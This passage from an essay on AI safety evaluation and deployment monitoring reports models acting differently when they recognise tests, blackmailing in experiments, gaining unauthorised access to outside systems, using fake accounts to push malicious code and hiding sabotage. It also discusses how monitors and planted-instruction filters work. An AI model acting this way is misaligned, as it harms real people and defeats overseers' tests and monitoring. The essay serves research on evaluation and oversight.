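That year Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared a range of these methods on seven sets of images, using the same network and tuning effort for each. On average, none beat carefully done ordinary training by more than one percentage point. They also stressed that researchers must specify how they choose among versions of a system, because picking the version that does best on sketches would make the sketches part of development.

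In 2021 Junbum Cha and colleagues averaged a network's weights over many stages of training and reported an average gain of 1.6 percentage points over earlier results. Systems such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, made much larger gains. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness and found that the diversity of its training data was the main one.

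Diverse training data can make an otherwise unfamiliar condition familiar. In 2024, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings and other artistic images from a web-scale dataset and trained CLIP models on the remaining photographs. They found that a significant part of the earlier performance on artistic images depended on having seen such images in training. The wider data did improve the results, but those results are weaker evidence of how a system will handle something truly new.

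Those experiments measured whether image classifiers gave the right answer. They provide no direct evidence about whether an agent keeps the intended goal.

### Policies that pass the same tests and then differ

A training method is *underspecified* if it can produce several policies that do equally well in testing but behave differently elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google demonstrated this in 2020 by training 50 copies of an image classifier with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting point. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on some kinds of distorted image, such as heavily pixelated ones. Classifiers for eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training.

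Developers therefore couldn't use the ordinary test score to choose which copy to release. The experiment also suggests a check that takes little compute, at least for small models. Developers can train several copies and run them in unfamiliar environments. If the copies behave differently, the training data didn't determine their behavior there.

Agreement between the copies is harder to interpret, and Parker's analysis of climate models helps explain why. If models of similar quality agree almost unanimously on many questions of one type, and aren't too dependent on each other, they are probably either very reliable or very unreliable on such questions, because models of middling quality would disagree more often. Scientists can infer that the models are reliable only if they have another reason to think they aren't very unreliable.

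Copies of a trained policy may agree only because they learned from the same environments. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, for example, behaved alike because they had trained on the same ambiguous levels. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the training environments distinguish the intended goal from its likely substitutes, though disagreement is still a clear warning.

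### Models that recognise tests

All these checks assume that a policy behaves in a test as it would in the same situation in real use, but a model that can recognise tests may behave differently. The signs of a test are in effect another parameter of the environment, with the same value in every test and a different value in deployment. As with the position of the coin in CoinRun, a change in this parameter can reveal the difference between a policy that behaves well and one that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, even though the two look identical in the data.

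Language models have been able to tell tests from real use for some time. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models judge whether transcripts came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Anthropic now measures whether recognising a test affects what a model does. An investigating system uses interpretability tools to examine transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus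 5.5.

These figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either. It also distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A model with perfect awareness and perfect invariance would pose no problem for testing.

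Earlier models behaved quite differently depending on whether they believed they were in a test. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Other differences between the runs might explain part of this gap. Later that year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found more direct evidence by changing how strongly models believed they were in a test. The models covertly broke rules less often when they believed it and more often when they didn't.

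If a model recognises a share a of test scenarios, the measured failure rate is

a · f_R + (1 − a) · f_U,

where f_R is its failure rate when it recognises the test and f_U is the rate when it doesn't. With Opus 4's two rates and a = 90%, a test would report about 11%, although the model would blackmail someone in about 55% of similar situations that it took to be real. Newer models may have very different rates, but the example shows why developers need to estimate f_U separately.

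Results with no failures need a similar correction. Suppose a model would behave well in every scenario it recognised as a test, whatever it would do in real use. If it recognised 43% of 1,000 scenarios, only the other 570 would be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.5%. The correction would be larger if the model mostly recognised the scenarios with the strongest temptations, since few of these would remain among the 570.

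A model could also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so the same flaw appeared in several tests.

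In a separate case, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

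Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports two possible explanations: improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. Improvement from training should carry over to real use, but much of the improvement from test awareness might not. A lower failure rate on the same test can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce it.

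Researchers can learn more by changing whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of these changes made misbehaviour more common. Such interventions may also affect other things the model represents, so the result is a rough estimate of how much awareness of being tested affects behaviour.

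### Tests built from real use

Developers can also make tests more like deployment by building them from records of real use. They remove personal information from a past conversation, have the new model continue it from some point, and examine what it does. The requests are then as untidy and varied as real ones, and each kind appears about as often as it does in deployment. OpenAI's simulations on internal coding traffic are an example.

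This removes many artificial features, but not all of them. When a model takes an action that the original system didn't take, developers have to simulate the result, and the simulation may be unconvincing. Old records also contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most for safety.

Developers still need invented scenarios to test for rare dangers. They could report these results separately from those for replayed conversations, where a low failure rate supports a claim about ordinary use. A low failure rate in invented scenarios supports a claim about serious temptations only if the model responded as it would to real ones.

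### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers combine several kinds of evidence to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for catastrophic harm from misaligned models. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. It uses four claims to argue that severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely".

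| Basis for the claim | How likely the report considers such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

The combined conclusion is stronger than any of its parts, which is reasonable if the parts could fail separately. If each part cuts the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, four independent parts cut them by a factor of 81. But if earlier and current models had both recognised the tests, the first and last rows could be wrong for the same reason. Counting those two rows as one would reduce the factor to 27. Parker raised the same problem of shared errors for climate models.

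The report's main claim about context-dependent misalignment is that the expected harm is low. It does not claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, which is appropriate because no set of tests can include every context. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

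In October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but it relied mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

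Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the argument without rerunning the tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

An argument from limited capabilities avoids much of the difficulty of this inference. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, developers don't need to know whether its good behaviour in tests would continue elsewhere. But they still need to check that it isn't hiding abilities, and to make the argument again for each more capable model. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, in which case tests of one model could give little warning about the next.

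## Monitoring deployment and revising the training distribution

A safety argument that is sound when a model is released can be wrong six months later, because users, attackers and the product change. Climate planners expect such changes. RDM seldom produces a fixed plan, because analysts often find that no fixed plan does well in every future and that expensive measures are worth their cost in only some. It is often cheaper to start with modest measures and decide in advance what would justify more.

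In *Methods for Decision Making Under Conditions of Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, Miro describes such a choice in Los Angeles, which had a plan to meet federal water-quality standards by 2035. Analysts tested the plan under 282 combinations of climate and land use. It generally missed its goals when heavy storms grew and hard surfaces covered too much of the ground. The analysts then compared three strategies.

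| Strategy | If the current plan is adequate | If it is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | Meets the goals at the lowest cost | Misses the goals at the highest cost |
| Start with the current plan and prepare to expand it | Meets the goals at slightly higher cost | Meets the goals at slightly higher cost |
| Start with the expanded plan | Meets the goals at the highest cost | Meets the goals at the lowest cost |

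Under the middle strategy, the city would expand the plan if it failed to change its land use as required and climate scientists could not rule out bigger storms.

### Signposts, triggers and tipping points

Assumption-based planning involves listing a plan's load-bearing assumptions, monitoring them, and preparing for the possibility that they fail. A *signpost* is an observable sign that an assumption is failing or likely to fail. A *shaping action* makes the assumption less likely to fail, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of an outdoor dinner that depends on good weather. A morning forecast of rain is a signpost, and reserving a table indoors would be a hedging action. Nobody can shape the weather, but an AI developer can shape some deployment conditions, for instance by keeping new tools switched off until someone has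 tested them.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* is a related method that puts possible measures in sequence. A measure reaches its *tipping point* when conditions change too much for it to meet the goals, and planners decide beforehand which measure comes next. In a Miami flood study that Miro summarises, local pumps and gates would be enough for half a foot of sea-level rise, which would occur around 2050 under a low projection and around 2025 under a high one. Raising buildings by six feet would work until 2050 even under the high projection. Planners can therefore install pumps first and monitor the sea level.

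The *trigger* is the value of a signpost at which the next action starts. It has to come before the tipping point, because pumps take time to build. If the signpost rises by g per week and the response takes L weeks, then

trigger = tipping point − g · L.

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) finds the two methods complementary. Robust Decision-Making is good at finding the conditions in which a plan fails but gives little guidance on setting triggers for changing it. The paper also uses a rule for deciding what to monitor. If an uncertain factor appears in every description of the plan's failures, planners should change the plan now. If it appears in only one, they can monitor it and adapt later. By this rule, if an office assistant's failures all involve long tasks, developers should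 improve its training on long tasks now instead of monitoring them and adapting later.

### A monitoring plan for an office assistant

Developers can write a similar plan for a deployed model by listing the conditions that its safety claim assumes. Each condition needs a measurable signal, a trigger and a response. The triggers below are invented.

| Assumption | Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
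| Few tasks use untested combinations of tools | Share of such tasks in the logs | 2.5% | Require human approval, then test and retrain |
| At most half of tasks contain planted instructions | Share in which a filter finds them | 30% | Restrict the assistant to approved websites |
| The monitor catches at least 80% of failures | Share of deliberately planted failures it catches | 85% | Have people review more tasks |
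| The assistant doesn't delete shared files without permission | Confirmed deletions | 1 | Withdraw the model and restore the previous version |

For the first row, suppose the company has promised that at most 5% of tasks will end in an unsafe action. With 1,000 clean tests and w = 5, the earlier limit on deployment risk is ε + (1 − ε) · 1.5%, where ε is the share of tasks outside the tested conditions. The tipping point is the value of ε at which this limit reaches 5%, which is about 3.55%.

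For simplicity, assume that tasks fall outside the tested conditions only when they use an untested combination of tools. In the logs for three successive weeks, such tasks make up 1.9%, 2.1% and 2.3% of the total, a rise of 0.2 percentage points per week. Testing new combinations and retraining takes five weeks. To finish by the time the share reaches 3.55%, the developers need to start when it reaches 3.55 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.55%, which they round down to 2.5%. The share reaches 2.5% in the fourth week, when the limit on the failure rate is about 4.0%.

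From then on, a person must approve any task with an untested combination before the assistant acts. At 10,000 tasks a week, that means about 250 approvals a week, or 12.5 hours of work at three minutes each. The developers also look for the combinations behind the increase. If ten of them account for half of the untested share, the developers can add those ten to the test ensemble. If the assistant then passes another 1,000 tests on the new mix, ε would fall to 1.25% and the limit to about 2.7%, as long as w is still at most 5. If it fails some of the tests, it needs retraining.

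The company has to log enough tasks for the trigger to work. At 2.5%, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points with 10,000 tasks, which is less than one week's growth. With 1,000 tasks it is about 0.5 points, so the trigger could go off weeks too early or too late by chance.

The company should also set the trigger before release, for the same reason it should choose a criterion before testing. By the fourth week, paying customers may already rely on the new combinations.

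### What the logs can add to training

Logs tell developers how often each combination occurs in deployment, which they didn't know when they chose the original training distribution. Copying those frequencies into training would be a mistake, because a combination that makes up 0.1% of the log would then make up only 0.1% of the training data. That may be too little to affect what the model learns. In the maze experiments, distinguishing levels had to make up about 1% to 10% of the training levels when levels were sampled at random.

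Earlier restrictions also limit what the logs contain. If the company has never allowed the assistant to send money, the logs contain no payments, however often users would have asked for them. Logs are more useful for finding ordinary conditions that the developers missed. After retraining, the developers need to recalculate the limit on the failure rate and the triggers that depend on it.

### Limits on permitted conditions

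Companies that make driverless vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself. It may specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. If nobody has tested the vehicle in snow, the company can exclude snow instead of assuming it will be rare. Bonny and colleagues at Nuro treat scenario coverage as part of validating the company's domain.

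An office assistant's domain could list the permitted tools, folders and task lengths. Ordinary software can enforce these limits without relying on the model's judgement. In the worked example, blocking every untested combination would reduce ε to zero, but the assistant would turn away about 250 tasks a week. Other limits are harder to enforce because software cannot easily check, for example, whether a request conflicts with the system prompt.

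A system also needs a safe way to stop when conditions fall outside its domain, and stopping can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which was meant to make the situation safer. An office assistant that stops halfway through reorganising a shared folder could also leave it worse than before, so developers need to test the stopping procedure too.

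### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Where a simple rule can't identify an untested condition, developers can use a detector that scores how unusual each input looks. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, compared dozens of these detectors for image classifiers. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the best detectors picked out the unfamiliar one roughly 95% of the time when it was very different from the training images, but only about 80% of the time when it was similar to them. Newer detectors may do better, and these results don't directly apply to language-model agents.

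Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar tasks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar tasks and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 200 of 10,000 tasks are unfamiliar, the detector misses 20 of them and flags the other 180, along with 490 familiar tasks. Nearly three-quarters of the tasks sent to a human reviewer would be false alarms.

The same detector is more useful for tracking a trend. It flags 0.05 + 0.85ε of all tasks, so developers can estimate ε from the share of tasks flagged, even though individual flags are unreliable. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, a rise in flagged tasks from 6.7% to 8.4% would mean that ε had doubled from 2% to 4%.

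An input can look familiar and still cause a failure. A CoinRun level with a moved coin contains the same objects as any other level, so a detector that looks for strange images might not flag it.

### Utah's acne pilot

In a *staged release*, developers let more people use a system, or let it act with less supervision, as evidence of safety accumulates. Utah began such a trial in October 2026 with an app from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app treats only adults whose acne isn't severe and can prescribe only preapproved, non-oral treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its exemption for any service outside its approved proposal.

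| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample, afterwards |

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company's post, reports reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% monthly sample in the third, plus every case that involves a side effect or is passed by the app to a person. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

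The agreement target would stop most clearly inadequate systems. If each of the first 100 patients counts once, a system whose true agreement rate is 90% has about a 6% chance of reaching 95%, and one whose true rate is 93% has about a 29% chance. The requirement of no serious adverse events is a weaker test for rare harms, because a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients.

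Agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state office expects companies to publish how often the AI disagrees with physicians and how often physicians disagree with each other. Nolla Health could measure both in the first stage, when two physicians independently review each prescription, according to ABC News. The comparison would be fairer if the physicians chose a treatment before seeing the app's choice, which might otherwise influence them.

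The third stage relies on catching problems in a sample. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer-advocacy group, objected that earlier pilots of this type made human review occasional instead of continuous. One remedy is to make the stages reversible, so that a single serious error in the sample restores review of every prescription.

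A related Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has stricter targets for renewing psychiatric medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The system must also pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These rules protect individual patients even before a pattern appears in the monthly data.

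### When monitoring comes too late

A staged release suits acne cream because most mistakes are mild and physicians can correct them. Monitoring is much less useful when the first failure is irreversible, as when an assistant sends confidential files to a stranger. Developers can sometimes make the action reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or delaying outgoing messages. They can also set triggers on near misses, such as attempts that a permission system blocked. They can require human approval for every action that nobody can undo, although people who approve hundreds of requests a week may stop reading them carefully.

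Some harms take longer to appear than a pilot lasts. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medications. The board warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". Neither a twelve-month pilot nor a physician who checks only the renewal request is likely to detect much of this harm. Giving a random sample of patients a full examination and following them for longer than the pilot would provide a better signal.

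Harm is also hard to observe when a model hides it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did after sabotaging a simulated experiment. Action logs that the model can't change are more reliable than its own reports.

Conditions can also change faster than developers can retrain. If the share of untested tool combinations rose by one percentage point a week, it would rise by five points during the five-week response. The formula would then put the trigger at 3.55 − 5 = −1.45%, so retraining would be too late even if it began when the share was zero. Attackers can change their methods within hours, while water planners rarely face such rapid change.

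The available responses are measures that take effect immediately, such as blocking a tool, requiring human approval again or restoring an older model. Developers have to build and test these measures before release. Restoring an older model helps only if that model can handle the new conditions, which is unlikely when an attack exploits a weakness that both versions share. In that case, developers may have to switch off the affected function until they have a fix.
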